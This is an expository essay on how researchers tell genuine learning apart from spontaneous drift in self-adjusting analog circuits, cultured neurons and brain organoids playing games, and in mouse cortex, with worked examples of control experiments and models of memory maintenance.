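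How to reduce an error depends on where it enters. *Supervised learning in physical networks*, which proposed the learning rule, simulated a network of 512 nodes with two kinds of random error. When the error was in the measurements, moving the clamped output further towards the label helped, because it made the difference between the copies easier to detect. When the conductances themselves changed at random, moving the output further could not help, but doubling the learning rate did, because learning then outpaced the random changes. Speeding up learning should not help in the transistor circuit, because the components that set its learning speed also scale its bias, so a faster circuit would drift faster by the same factor. An operator might therefore test for a fault in the update circuit by speeding up learning. If the final error stays the same, the fault may lie there. Nobody appears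 to have tried this test, and a conflict between tasks could produce the same result.

### Overclamping

Ordinary training in this circuit weakens its own signal. The trainer nudges the clamped output by a fraction of the remaining error, so the difference between the two copies shrinks as the network improves. The bias does not shrink, and eventually it dominates. Dillavou and colleagues designed a different procedure, overclamping, which changes both the size and the duration of the nudge:

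1. The trainer reads the free output and checks whether it is above or below the label.
2. It moves the clamped output in the right direction by a nearly constant amount, however small the error is. In the experiments this was about 0.11 volts, for labels of only 0.018 volts.
3. It leaves learning on for a time proportional to the error, so that small errors cause brief updates.

The learning signal then stays larger than the bias, and as an error approaches zero, both stop acting at the same time. In the two-resistor example, the ordinary pull on the first gate voltage falls to 2 volts per second when the voltage is 0.04 volts from its target, which is just enough to balance the bias. A constant pull of 20 volts per second would carry the voltage the rest of the way, and the shrinking bursts would keep it from overshooting.

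The experimenters compared the two procedures on eight points arranged in a circle, which the network had to divide into two classes. They varied the size of the circle and tried all eight straight divisions of the points. Ordinary clamping worked passably when the points were far apart but became much worse as the circle shrank. Overclamping classified every point correctly at every size.

Overclamping also allowed more delicate learning on the same kind of hardware. In *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent*, Dillavou, Rocks and colleagues (2025) looked for double descent, an effect known from digital networks in which performance on new data first worsens and then improves as the number of weights grows relative to the number of training examples. They found it with overclamping, but no task or layout they tried produced it without overclamping. Their typical run without overclamping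 had a training error more than 2,000 times higher than with it. That run's target voltages were also about five times larger, which could account for some of the gap because the error measure squares voltages.

In overclamping, a larger nudge gives a clearer signal but a less accurate estimate of the direction in which the weights should move. The lost accuracy did no harm in a network of 32 resistors, but its effect in larger hardware is unknown. Overclamping also does not oppose a push along a free direction. The trainer lengthened the bursts as the average error fell, to keep the total learning time in each pass constant, so by the bias equation the settings could keep drifting until every training error reached zero and learning stopped. The published comparison measured accuracy after training on one problem, and Dillavou and colleagues note that the altered timing makes a direct comparison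 with the alternating experiments difficult. It is therefore still unclear how well overclamping protects a task that the network is not practising.

Evidence about larger networks comes from simulation. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training networks of up to 13,664 simulated transistors with a related method. For classification, the trainer applies a nudge of fixed size only when the correct answer does not score higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer by a set margin. A network of 1,247 transistors recognised 98.1 per cent of handwritten digits, and 96.9 per cent after training with mismatched transistors and noisy voltage readings. The largest network learned to produce short sentences from a vocabulary of 122 words and symbols.

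These simulations included mismatches between the free and clamped copies, but software computed the updates without the constant output error that caused most of the drift in the real circuit, so they do not show how a large network would cope with that error. Pandey and colleagues also randomly disturbed the transistors of a trained network and found little loss of accuracy until the disturbance was many times larger than the manufacturer's figures imply. They suggest that such networks may tolerate moderate drift after training. That is plausible for random, limited drift, but drift that continues in one direction for as long as the machine learns could eventually exceed any fixed tolerance.

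### Behaviour that training does not exercise

These experiments suggest that a machine with more complicated behaviour could lose a disposition that its current training does not exercise, even while it appears to perform the trained task well. Dillavou and colleagues measured voltages, not refusals or preferences, but their equation does not depend on what the neglected task is about. They compare the sliding to representational drift in the brain, where the neurons that respond to a given thing gradually change while behaviour stays the same.

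Suppose the pipeline vehicle learned before launch to stop its thrusters when a diver comes near. After each dive it trains on recordings of following the pipe, and for a year it meets no divers. If its update circuits have a bias, its settings can drift so that it follows the pipe equally well but responds less and less to divers. Its inspection scores would not reveal this. Switching learning off would stop the drift but would not restore the lost response. The operator could discover the loss only by switching learning off and testing the vehicle on recordings of divers.

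The damage from such drift depends on whether a direction that is free for one task is also free for the others. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) proves that in a resistive network whose resistors are all trainable, multiplying every trainable parameter by the same number leaves all the hidden and output voltages unchanged. Drift in that direction would not affect any task, although it would change how much power the network uses. In the digit network of Pandey and colleagues, 225 gate voltages ended below the level at which their transistors normally conduct, so small changes in these voltages should also have little effect. In the two-task experiments, however, the directions that are free for one task are the ones that matter for the other.

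A high score may also reveal little about the state of the learning circuit. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* re-examined an earlier network of ordinary resistors that had appeared to learn to classify iris flowers. A conventional computer classified each flower by comparing the network's output with the average output for each species. The same procedure was right 97 per cent of the time when applied directly to the flower measurements, without the network. In simulations, the network still seemed to train successfully when the learning rule ran backwards. If an outside component does most of the classification, considerable drift in the circuit could go unnoticed even on the trained task.

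The short-cycle results suggest a partial remedy, which is to regularly mix a few recordings of divers into the vehicle's training on pipes. Each session would then pull the relevant settings back before they had moved far. A small error would remain, as in the first row of the table, and the operator would have to know which behaviours to rehearse and keep correct labels for them. Labels stored outside the vehicle are an external reference only for the behaviours they describe. If the vehicle treated its own retraining as maintenance and used only pipe recordings, it would restore its pipe-following after every dive but leave any change in its response to divers uncorrected.

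## Neurons grown on electrodes: learning measured against spontaneous change

A culture of living neurons keeps changing even if nobody trains it, and it follows no drift law like that of phase-change memory. Experimenters must therefore measure how much a culture changes on its own before they can tell whether training has altered it.

The neurons grow in a dish on a multielectrode array, a grid of electrodes that can record the cells' signals and stimulate them. Massobrio, Tessadori and colleagues explain in *In Vitro Studies of Neuronal Networks and Synaptic Plasticity* (2015) that the electrodes are about the size of a cell, a typical array has 60, and a culture can survive for several weeks in an incubator. The cells connect to one another, replace their worn parts, mature and eventually die. Their connections, called synapses, change with activity and to some extent without it. Much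 of the cells' spontaneous activity comes in bursts, when most of the network fires together for up to about two seconds.

Cultured neurons have no designed learning rule, so the distinction between designed learning and hardware drift needs adapting. In a culture, learning is a lasting change caused by the experimenter's stimulation, and drift is any change that would have happened without it.

### The hour before training

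Several groups had reported such learning by the early 2000s. In 1998 Maeda and colleagues sent rapid trains of pulses through five electrodes at once, and test pulses set off bursts more often afterwards. A year later, Jimbo and colleagues trained a culture through one electrode and then tested all 64. The responses to any one test electrode either all grew or all shrank across the array. In 2001 Shahaf and Marom stimulated cultures repeatedly until a chosen response appeared, then stopped. In later rounds, the response appeared after fewer repetitions.

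Wagenaar, Pine and Potter (2006), in *Searching for plasticity in dissociated cortical cultures on multi-electrode arrays*, knew of no independent confirmation of these results. They tried a range of similar methods in 112 experiments on 18 cultures of rat neurons, and counted a change as learning only if stimulation caused it and it lasted about an hour or more. Each experiment had a control hour and a baseline hour without training, then the training stimulation, then a further hour of measurement. This gave two changes to compare:

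induced change = |hour after training − baseline hour|

spontaneous change = |baseline hour − control hour|

Training has had a detectable effect only if the induced change is reliably larger than the spontaneous one.

Suppose that two cultures produce these numbers of bursts:

| Culture | Control hour | Baseline hour | Hour after training | Change after training | Change before training | Difference |
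|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 480 | 565 | +85 | +80 | +5 |
| B | 478 | 480 | 565 | +85 | +2 | +83 |

Culture A was already gaining 80 bursts an hour, so subtracting that drift from the rise of 85 leaves only 5. An experimenter who began recording in the baseline hour would miss the drift and report learning in both cultures, because the rise of 85 passes the usual significance test. If bursts occur independently, the chance variation in each count is roughly its square root, which gives the rise a standard error of 32.

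Culture B looks more promising, though the subtraction uses three uncertain counts, one of them twice, which raises the standard error to 54. One such culture would be weak evidence, but the average of eight would be convincing, with a standard error of 19. Drift can also speed up or reverse from one hour to the next, so the control hour does not predict exactly what an untrained culture would have done. Wagenaar and colleagues therefore compared the sizes of the two changes over many experiments.

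Their first series of experiments tested whether strong stimulation through five to ten electrodes changed the rate of spontaneous bursts. In 27 of 28 experiments, the induced change was not significantly larger than the spontaneous one. In the other experiment it was significantly larger, but the burst rate fell, whereas Maeda and colleagues had found that it rose. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 28 experiments.

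The pattern that Jimbo and colleagues had found also appeared in the second series. After training, responses to some electrodes grew across the whole array, while responses to others shrank. But changes of the same kind and size also appeared between the control hour and the baseline hour, without any training.

Wagenaar and colleagues traced the pattern to bursts. Most test pulses produced between 10 and 100 spikes (the neurons' electrical impulses) across the array, but a pulse that set off a burst could produce more than 500. Suppose each electrode delivers 20 test pulses an hour, and a pulse produces 50 spikes without a burst and 800 with one. If four pulses set off bursts in one hour and five in the next, the average response rises by 19 per cent, from 200 to 237.5 spikes, without any synapse having to change. Because a burst involves nearly every recording site, the increase appears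 across the array. Wagenaar and colleagues doubted that bursts fully explained the earlier result, because Jimbo and colleagues had found that the direction of change depended on how similar the responses to the test and training electrodes had been beforehand.

In the third series, the experimenters stimulated pairs of electrodes in quick succession and recorded at sites that responded to both. With the one method that worked, responses to the first electrode grew slightly and responses to the second shrank. Both changes were larger than the spontaneous changes and the changes for untrained electrodes. A known rule of synaptic change would explain this: a synapse strengthens if it is active just before the receiving cell fires and weakens if it is active just after.

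The original paper attributed this success to the wrong method. In *Correction* (2007), Wagenaar, Pine and Potter explain that they had confused the codes of two datasets. The effect came from pulses 5 milliseconds apart in cultures where added magnesium suppressed spontaneous bursts, not from the longer training in which background electrical stimulation suppressed them. The researchers withdrew a paragraph arguing for combining electrical suppression with strong training. The corrected result is based on 167 pairs of stimulating and recording electrodes, but these are not 167 independent tests because they came from only eight experiments on four cultures.

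In most of the methods that failed, responses after training differed from those in the baseline hour by more than the trial-to-trial variation, so without the control hour the change would have looked like learning.

Such a negative result does not show that cultures cannot learn. The cells reacted to drugs as expected, and stimulating one electrode every second for an hour temporarily weakened the responses to that electrode. Wagenaar and colleagues suggest that bursts may quickly undo changes that would otherwise last, that earlier bursts may already have strengthened the synapses to their limit, or that the cultures may lack chemical signals that a brain supplies. In one set of experiments, the added magnesium was also still wearing off during the control hour, which made the spontaneous change larger than usual and could have hidden a small effect of training.

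### DishBrain

DishBrain connects a culture to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a paddle must intercept a moving ball. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports that both mouse and human neurons improved at the game within five minutes.

Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position to the culture. The choice of electrode represented one axis, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 a second, represented the other. Activity in some regions of the culture moved the paddle up, and in others moved it down. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the game restarted with the ball moving in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues chose this feedback because a theory called the free energy principle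 predicts that the cells will come to act in ways that avoid unpredictable input.

Each session lasted 20 minutes. The main measure was the average rally length, the number of hits before a miss, and the experimenters compared the first 5 minutes with the last 15. Over 399 sessions, only the groups with neurons playing the full game improved. The other groups tested different explanations for an improvement:

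| Control condition | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Nutrient liquid without cells | Stimulation leaks into the recording and steers the paddle |
| Neurons without information about the ball | Spontaneous activity moves the paddle better as time passes |
| Paddle driven by computer-generated noise | Chance, or the game itself, produces longer rallies later |

The noise-driven paddle moved more than the neurons' paddle but did no better than the other controls, so extra movement alone does not explain the neurons' improvement. Kidney-derived cells, which are electrically inactive, did not improve either.

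A second experiment varied the feedback over 486 sessions. One condition used the full feedback. Another replaced the stimulation after hits and misses with silence but still restarted the game after a miss. A third gave no feedback, and the ball bounced and play continued. Only the cultures with full feedback improved significantly over a session. In the last 15 minutes, the cultures that received silence did better than those without feedback, which suggests that the interruption itself has some effect.

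The size of the improvement is harder to judge. In the main comparison, the t value (the average change divided by its standard error) was 10.44 for human neurons and 6.15 for mouse neurons. Both values are large, but t grows with the number of observations as well as with the size of the effect. The 138 human sessions came from 11 cultures and the 101 mouse sessions from nine. Treating every session as independent would overstate the certainty, because sessions with the same culture are likely to be alike. Human neurons also began worse than the noise-driven paddle and the cell-free dish, so part of their gain was a recovery from a poor start. By the last 15 minutes, however, both kinds of neurons had longer rallies than all three control groups.

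None of these conditions was a sham control, in which the culture would receive the same hit and miss stimulation but at moments unrelated to its play. Neurons without ball information received no stimulation, and the silent condition removed most of the extra pulses. The experiments therefore show that the full feedback made a difference, but not whether the cells were responding to its connection with hits and misses or to the additional stimulation. Wagenaar and colleagues had already found that repeated stimulation can temporarily change responses without any learning.

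Another objection is that hydrogels, which are water-filled polymers without any cells, have also appeared to learn Pong. *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, a 2024 preprint by Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues, notes this result and calls for suitable controls and careful interpretation. A material whose response depends on past currents might improve its score without anything like synaptic learning. DishBrain's cell-free and non-neural controls are evidence against this explanation in its own equipment, though they do not rule out every kind of temporary change in living tissue.

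The word "sentience" in the title has also drawn objections, because many readers take it to mean the capacity to feel. Kagan and colleagues define it as responsiveness to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. Under that definition, the claim depends on the evidence for learning and does not concern whether the neurons feel anything.

*Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a later study from the same group, compared how quickly cultures and three standard learning algorithms learn. The algorithms were limited to 70 rounds of the game, about as many as a culture plays in a session, and the cultures did better on several measures. This supports the claim that cultures adapt quickly, but a comparison with algorithms does not replace a control in which cultures receive sham feedback.

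When Kagan and colleagues tested cultures on three days, performance late in a session did not rise significantly from one day to the next. The cells may have adapted again each time without storing much.

### Organoids and the falling pole

Robbins and colleagues grew cortical organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue, from mouse stem cells. The task was cartpole, in which a controller pushes a virtual cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They selected two neurons to receive the pole's angle and two whose firing pushed the cart. A round ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

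The organoid received no training signal while the pole was up. A signal could follow only after the pole fell, and only if the average time over the last 5 rounds was below the average over the last 20. Robbins and colleagues compared three conditions:

- With no training, the organoid played without these signals.
- In random training, the signal stimulated five neurons, chosen at random from a set of candidates.
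- In adaptive training, a computer program chose two neurons, favouring pairs whose stimulation had preceded better performance in the past.

Each period of play lasted about 15 minutes, usually followed by 45 minutes of rest. The experimenters counted a period as proficient if its result would have ranked in the top 1 per cent of those from the best random computer controller. Across 16 organoids, 3 of 131 periods without training were proficient (2.3 per cent), compared with 3 of 68 with random training (4.4 per cent) and 21 of 92 with adaptive training (22.8 per cent). Adaptive training had a clear advantage, but the evidence that random training had any effect is much weaker.

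UC Santa Cruz (2026) reports more striking figures for the version published in 2026, with 4.5 per cent success under random training and 46 per cent under consistent adaptive training. These figures come from tests with different schedules. The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* reports that success rates above 45 per cent came from organoids that received only adaptive training, and that the rate was 23 per cent when the training conditions alternated. The lower figure is fairer to compare with random training, because the alternating conditions were tested on the same organoids during the same long experiments, so slow drift probably affected them all.

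The untrained periods test whether an organoid improves through playing alone or through spontaneous change. Random training tests whether stimulation after poor performance is enough to improve it. This is close to the sham control that DishBrain lacked, but random training stimulated five neurons and adaptive training only two. Part of the improvement under adaptive training may come from stimulating fewer neurons rather than from the choice of neurons.

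Some of the learning also takes place outside the tissue, because the program keeps a record of which pairs have worked and improves it as training continues. The program might find a pair that briefly puts the organoid into a state suited to balancing, without creating any lasting skill. That would be useful control of a living network, but it would end when the program was switched off.

The organoids' performance after a rest fits this possibility. According to Broken House Company's *Brain organoids learn to play a video game* (2026), it had dropped back to its starting level when they returned to the task after 45 minutes. Wagenaar and colleagues would not have counted such a brief change as learning, because they required the change to last about an hour. In Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game*, Lena Smirnova, a neurobiologist who works on organoids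 at another university, calls short-term memory "a very good step" towards the long-term memory that organoids have yet to show.

### Activity that moves while the electrodes stay put

Longer experiments would test persistence better, but they also give a culture more time to drift. Takehana, Akita and Takahashi (2026), in *Dynamic Sampling of Non-Stationary Spontaneous Activity in Dissociated Neuronal Networks*, measured this drift in nine 34-hour recordings of untrained rat neurons. They followed 529 neighbouring electrodes and listed the 100 most active in each half-hour. By the end, 47.8 per cent of the original 100 had dropped out of the list. That is more than half the turnover expected from a complete reshuffle of activity, which would have kept about 19 of the 100 by chance and replaced the other 81.

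Such turnover can distort a test of learning. The array has 26,400 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at once, so experimenters usually scan it, choose the active electrodes and keep recording from those. If activity then moves elsewhere, the recorded neurons seem to fall silent, although the network may be as active as before. Activity has little time to move during a 20-minute game, but some of the organoid experiments ran for more than a day.

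Takehana and colleagues designed a program that re-estimates each electrode's activity every half-hour and moves the recording channels accordingly. After 34 hours, it captured 17.2 percentage points more of the available activity than a fixed selection of electrodes did. But moving the channels complicates a test of learning, because responses before and after training may then come from different cells. Researchers would have to apply the same selection rule to trained and untrained cultures, or keep some channels on fixed electrodes while the others move.

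Researchers can also mistake drift for learning when they search for the best stimulation settings. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had 26 cultures steer a simulated agent towards food, and searched about 1,300 combinations of settings for those that produced learning. They retested the best 64 four times each and kept 12. With so many combinations, some will score well because a culture happened to drift in a helpful direction. The retests reduce this risk, but testing the final 12 on fresh cultures would reduce it further.

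Their mathematical model allows for spontaneous change explicitly:

θ(t) = g(i(t − 1); θ(t − 1))

Here θ is everything in the network that determines its responses, and g is the process that changes θ. The input i can be the network's own last response, feedback on its score, or nothing. Learning and drift thus leave only their combined result, as in the self-adjusting resistor networks.

### A convincing test

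A stronger experiment would first record each culture for several hours without training, to measure how fast it usually drifts and how much that rate varies. The experimenters would assign the cultures at random to real or sham feedback. For the sham, they could replay the feedback recorded from another culture's session, which matches the amount and pattern of stimulation but does not depend on the culture's own successes and failures. The trained group would have to improve more than the sham group, and the experimenters would count cultures, not sessions or electrodes, as the independent cases.

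Sham feedback could also measure drift in a self-adjusting resistor network. Pausing training would not reveal this drift, because the drift would stop too. If the trainer continually sets the label equal to the network's own output, the update circuits keep running with no error to correct, so any steady movement of the gate voltages comes from bias in those circuits.

To test persistence, the experimenters would switch off all feedback, let the cultures rest and then have both groups play again. The trained group would still have to outperform the sham group, because drift can also cause lasting change. If the difference had vanished after 45 minutes, the cultures might have adapted only briefly, or spontaneous change might have erased something they had stored. The experimenters could test separate groups after 1, 5, 15 and 45 minutes to measure how quickly the advantage faded, then compare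 that rate with the drift they had measured before training.

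## Memory in the brain: how stored information survives changing synapses

The cortical organoids lost their skill at balancing a pole within 45 minutes, whereas an animal can keep a skill for months while the neurons behind it change. *Causes and consequences of representational drift* (Rule, O'Leary and Harvey, 2019) describes a 2017 experiment in which Laura Driscoll and colleagues observed this in mice. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where a visual cue signalled whether to turn left or right for a reward. They chose correctly more than 90 per cent of the time for weeks. Meanwhile, the experimenters recorded hundreds of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, a region that mice need for this task. Each neuron tended to fire at one stage of the run, and together the neurons covered the whole route.

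On any one day the coverage was complete, but the neurons providing it changed over time. Most often, an active neuron fell silent or a silent one became active. Less often, a neuron began to fire at a different place. After some weeks almost the whole pattern was new, with no measurable effect on behaviour, a phenomenon called representational drift.

The term "representational drift" does not imply a cause, which may be hardware drift, learning or both. The mice kept learning about other things outside the maze. When Driscoll and colleagues taught them new associations, the neurons that represented the old associations also took part in learning the new ones. Changes that look like drift in one task may therefore come from learning in another.

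### Reading a code that moves

Other parts of the brain have to make use of the drifting activity. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, used the maze recordings to ask whether fixed connections could do so. They estimated a mouse's position, speed and heading as weighted sums of the recorded activity:

x(t) = Mᵀz(t)

z is the list of the neurons' activities, M contains the weights and x is the estimate. A single neuron that receives input from this region could compute something similar. When the weights were fitted to data from the same day, the estimated position was wrong by 47 centimetres on average, compared with about 1.5 metres for guessing. Weights fitted to one day's data gave larger errors on other days, and the errors grew with the time between the days. Among neurons that strongly preferred one place, 60 per cent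 had changed their preference after two weeks and 80 per cent after 30 days.

Fixed weights would keep working if the activity drifted only in directions that do not affect the weighted sum, much as the resistor network's settings could move along a free direction. Part of the drift was of this kind, since one set of weights fitted to all the days together did better than it would have if the drift had been random. That set still did worse than weights fitted afresh each day, so some of the drift affected the sum. Allowing the weights to change by roughly 12 to 25 per cent between sessions recovered most of the lost accuracy.

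A simple learning rule that adjusts each weight according to the latest error could also follow the drift. But this rule needs to know the error. In the analysis, the computer supplied the mouse's true position, an external reference that a brain region does not always have.

### Synapses that change without activity

Experimenters can partly separate the causes of synaptic change by blocking neural activity, which prevents most known forms of learning, and measuring how much change continues. Raman and O'Leary (2021), in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, collected studies that did this, along with others that used a different method. The main results were:

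| Neurons | Measurement | Share of change not due to activity |
|---|---|---|
| Visual cortex of living mice in enriched surroundings | Turnover of synapses in two days: 15% normally, 7–8% with firing blocked | About 50% |
| Cultured rat hippocampus | Daily formation and loss of synapses: 32.8% normally, 22.0% with a main learning pathway blocked | About 67% |
| Cultured rat cortex | Index of changes in the ranking of synapses by strength: 0.4 normally, 0.3 with firing blocked | About 75% |
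| Cultured mouse cortex | Changes in pairs of synapses that join the same two cells | 62–64% |
| Mouse cortex after death | Sizes of synapses that join the same two cells | 66–77% |

The last two rows rely on a natural comparison between two synapses that connect the same pair of neurons and so have had the same activity on both sides. If activity alone determined how synapses change, the two would match, so the size of their difference indicates how much of the change has some other cause.

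Blocking neural activity with drugs resembles pausing the learning in a phase-change memory chip, because the change that continues measures drift. But the drugs may affect synapses in other ways, and a culture of neurons has no task to remember. Raman and O'Leary find the experiment on living mice the most convincing. It counted synapses that appeared and disappeared, and they would like similar experiments to also measure changes in synaptic strength.

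### The goggle experiment

In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, Bauer, Lewin and colleagues (2024) changed what mice saw instead of blocking activity. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to lines at one angle, their preferred orientation. In six mice with normal vision, these preferences drifted slowly, by a median of about 0.3 degrees a day. Changes in running or arousal between sessions did not explain the drift.

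Seven other mice wore goggles with cylindrical lenses for 28 days, so they could see only lines of one orientation. On average, the neurons' preferences moved towards that orientation. But they drifted about as far as preferences did under normal vision, and preferences that started far from the visible orientation moved no further than those that started close to it.

Bauer and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the data. When they swapped the sizes of the changes among neurons but kept each neuron's direction of change, the overall movement towards the visible orientation was much the same. When they swapped the directions and kept the sizes, that movement disappeared. Experience had affected the direction in which preferences drifted, but had no detectable effect on how far they drifted. This analysis excluded about half of the 835 neurons because they had gained or lost a clear preference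 during the experiment.

Someone who measured only the amount of change would have missed the effect of the goggles. The same could happen with learning chips. Two chips might drift equally far, one at random and the other towards whatever its recent data contained, and the operator would have to compare the direction of the changes with the data to tell them apart.

To explain the result, Bauer and colleagues built a model in which each synapse's strength w changes for two reasons:

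Δw = ρ(w)(kH + ξ)

H is Hebbian learning, which strengthens a synapse when the neurons on both sides are active together, and k sets the strength of this learning. The random term ξ does not require activity, and ρ(w) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones. The model fitted best when the random part was larger than the learning, so that the random part determined most of the distance and learning added a consistent direction. The model predicts that over periods much longer than 28 days, neurons far from the visible orientation would begin to move further than the others, so the finding about size may hold only for short experiments.

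Under normal vision, the same learning helps maintain preferences because seeing lines of every orientation keeps reinforcing the existing connections. When Bauer and colleagues removed the learning from the model, preferences drifted more. Nobody has yet tested this prediction in the same way in animals, and the related evidence is mixed. In another laboratory's experiment, preferences changed less during about eight days in darkness than during a similar period of normal vision, though the dark period always came second, which may account for part of the difference. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, repeated experience of the same place seems to increase drift.

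The model also fails to explain the mice's recovery after the goggles came off. Within three weeks, the mice had largely regained their original spread of preferences, but the model had only partly recovered after almost three simulated years. Bauer and colleagues suggest that some synapses may hardly change, and so preserve part of the original state and help the others return to it.

### Three other explanations of drift

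In a second group of models, drift comes from continual, slightly noisy learning. The noise changes synaptic strengths at random, and learning corrects only the changes that harm performance, so the network wanders along its free directions from one good combination of strengths to another.

Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024), in *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, argue that this drift can have a direction. They trained an artificial network to predict what an agent in a corridor would see next, adding noise to every update, and kept training it long after its error had stopped falling. During this extra training, the number of active units gradually fell, while the average unit carried more information about the agent's position.

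The network drifts in a particular direction because of the shape of the error around each solution. This shape is like a valley with a level floor and sides that are steep at one end and gentle at the other. Noise keeps pushing the network up the sides, and learning brings it back down by the steepest route. Because the sides become gentler towards one end, that route leads slightly towards that end, and the small displacements add up. This slow drift towards gentler slopes is called implicit regularization. In almost all of the 1,151 simulations, the network first learned quickly and then drifted slowly in this way. In recordings of the hippocampus from four laboratories, the number of active cells also fell over days while the information per cell rose.

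With ordinary gradient descent and no added noise, the network stopped changing once it had learned the task. The trend therefore needs both the noise and the learning rule, and an investigator could not assign part of it to each. An investigator could still look for the trend by counting the active units over time. A steady fall in the number suggests directed movement, whereas a constant number suggests random wandering if different units become active.

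A third possibility is that neurons' responses drift while their synapses stay the same. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated 2,592 neurons with fixed connections and varied only their excitability, or how easily each neuron fires. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, so they begin to respond to some of its stimuli and their preferences shift towards its own. Neurons gradually gained and lost responses and their preferences shifted, roughly as in experiments, but the network's output remained accurate when read with the original weights.

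Under this explanation, the readout would not need repair. Because the connections are fixed, each neuron's preference can move only a limited distance, and most changes in preference should remain near zero, whereas if the synapses wander without limit, the changes should eventually spread evenly over all angles. Changing excitability might account for much of the drift in the maze recordings, since most of the changes consisted of neurons falling silent or becoming active. But it would not alone account for the synaptic turnover that other experiments have measured directly.

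### Why compensation should not exceed fluctuation

If synapses change at random, some other change has to protect the memories they store. Raman and O'Leary show mathematically that this protective change should usually be smaller than the random change it opposes, or at most equal to it.

They begin by splitting every change in the weights over a short time into two parts:

Δw = Δc + Δε

The fluctuation Δε takes no account of the task. The compensation Δc reduces the error on the task, F, though it need not return the weights to their old values. Both parts affect the error:

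ΔF ≈ ∇F·Δc + ∇F·Δε + ½ΔcᵀHΔc + ½ΔεᵀHΔε + ΔcᵀHΔε

∇F is the slope of the error at the present weights. H is now the matrix of the error's curvatures, which describes how that slope changes as the weights change. The expansion is second-order, so it leaves out smaller terms that involve products of three or more weight changes.

The argument then makes these assumptions:

- The error varies smoothly with the weights, and the changes are small enough for the omitted terms not to matter.
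- Fluctuation is as likely to go uphill as downhill, so ∇F·Δε averages zero. The last term, which combines the two kinds of change, also averages zero.
- Compensation goes downhill on average.

Let c and e be the sizes of the compensation and the fluctuation, and q_c and q_e the curvature in their respective directions. Let s be the steepness of the descent in the direction of compensation. The average change in error is then

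ΔF = −sc + ½q_c c² + ½q_e e²

The last term shows why fluctuations increase the error on average, even though they are no more likely to go uphill than downhill. Near a good solution the error curves upwards like a bowl, so a step uphill adds more error than an equal step downhill removes. The middle term shows that compensation can overshoot, because a step that starts downhill may cross the bottom of the bowl and climb the other side.

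The best size of compensation is the one that makes ΔF as low as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = s/q_c. Once a memory has reached a steady state, the error no longer changes on average, so ΔF = 0. Replacing s with q_c c then gives

c/e = √(q_e/q_c)

Compensation should therefore be smaller than fluctuation whenever the error curves more sharply in the direction of compensation than in the direction of fluctuation. This is usually the case if the circuit follows the slope of the error, because the slope is greatest in the sharply curved directions. Fluctuation is unrelated to the task, so the error has only average curvature in its direction.

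In a network with two weights and curvatures of 9 and 1, the average curvature is 5. If both weights are equally far from their best values, the slope is nine times as steep in the first direction as in the second, and the curvature along the slope is (9³ + 1³)/(9² + 1²), or 8.9. The best compensation is then √(5/8.9) of the fluctuation, or about 75 per cent. With ten weights, one of curvature 9 and nine of curvature 1, the figure falls to 47 per cent, because most of the random change has little effect on the task and a small correction in the one sensitive direction repairs most of the harm.

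The ratio also depends on how the circuit learns. A rule that follows the slope only roughly needs more compensation, because some of its changes are wasted in other directions. A rule that tries random changes and keeps those that help should make compensation equal to fluctuation. The exception is a rule that also accounts for curvature in a network that still performs poorly, where compensation should be larger. Raman and O'Leary doubt that synapses could obtain the information such a rule needs. Compensation should also be larger while a circuit is still learning, because it has more error to remove.

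The experiments in the table agree with the bound, since at least half of the measured change does not depend on activity. Raman and O'Leary tentatively suggest that a large share of random change is a sign of precise learning. But the comparison counts all activity-dependent change as compensation, although some of it may be new learning. It also assumes that the brain has tuned the rate of compensation close to the best value. Finally, the theory concerns the size of the overall change in the weights, and the number of new and lost synapses is only an indirect measure of that.

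The assumption about fluctuation fails in a machine with a steady bias, like the resistor circuit, because once learning has settled slightly off target, the bias always pushes uphill. An engineer would have to account for the bias before applying the formula to such a circuit.

### A readout that trains itself

Raman and O'Leary's argument does not explain how a circuit detects a decline in its performance. A reward can provide this information, as it did after each correct run in the maze. In *Self-healing codes*, Rule and O'Leary (2022) asked how far a readout neuron could follow a drifting population without reward or external correction.

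Their simulated readout neuron receives input from 100 drifting neurons and fires when an animal is at one particular place. It keeps this role in the following way:

1. A few of the input neurons change their preferred places. Many others still fire at the original place, so the readout neuron fires there too, but more weakly.
2. The readout neuron has a target for how much its firing should vary. The weaker response falls short of this target and switches learning on.
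3. Hebbian learning strengthens the inputs that are active when the readout neuron fires. These include neurons that have only recently begun to prefer its place.
4. The response returns to its former strength, now with partly different inputs, and learning slows down again.

The readout neuron's own activity serves as the training signal. This works only if repair happens often enough that most of the inputs are still correct each time. In the simulation, the readout neuron kept its preferred place while the input population completely changed its preferences twice. When Rule and O'Leary let it adjust only its sensitivity, not its individual connections, it first compensated for the weaker input but eventually settled on a new, random place.

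The target is a standard of correctness that drift in the inputs does not alter, but it specifies only how strongly the neuron should respond, not what it should respond to. What the neuron represents can therefore slowly change, and over longer periods many readout neurons shifted towards a few prominent places and lost their original ones.

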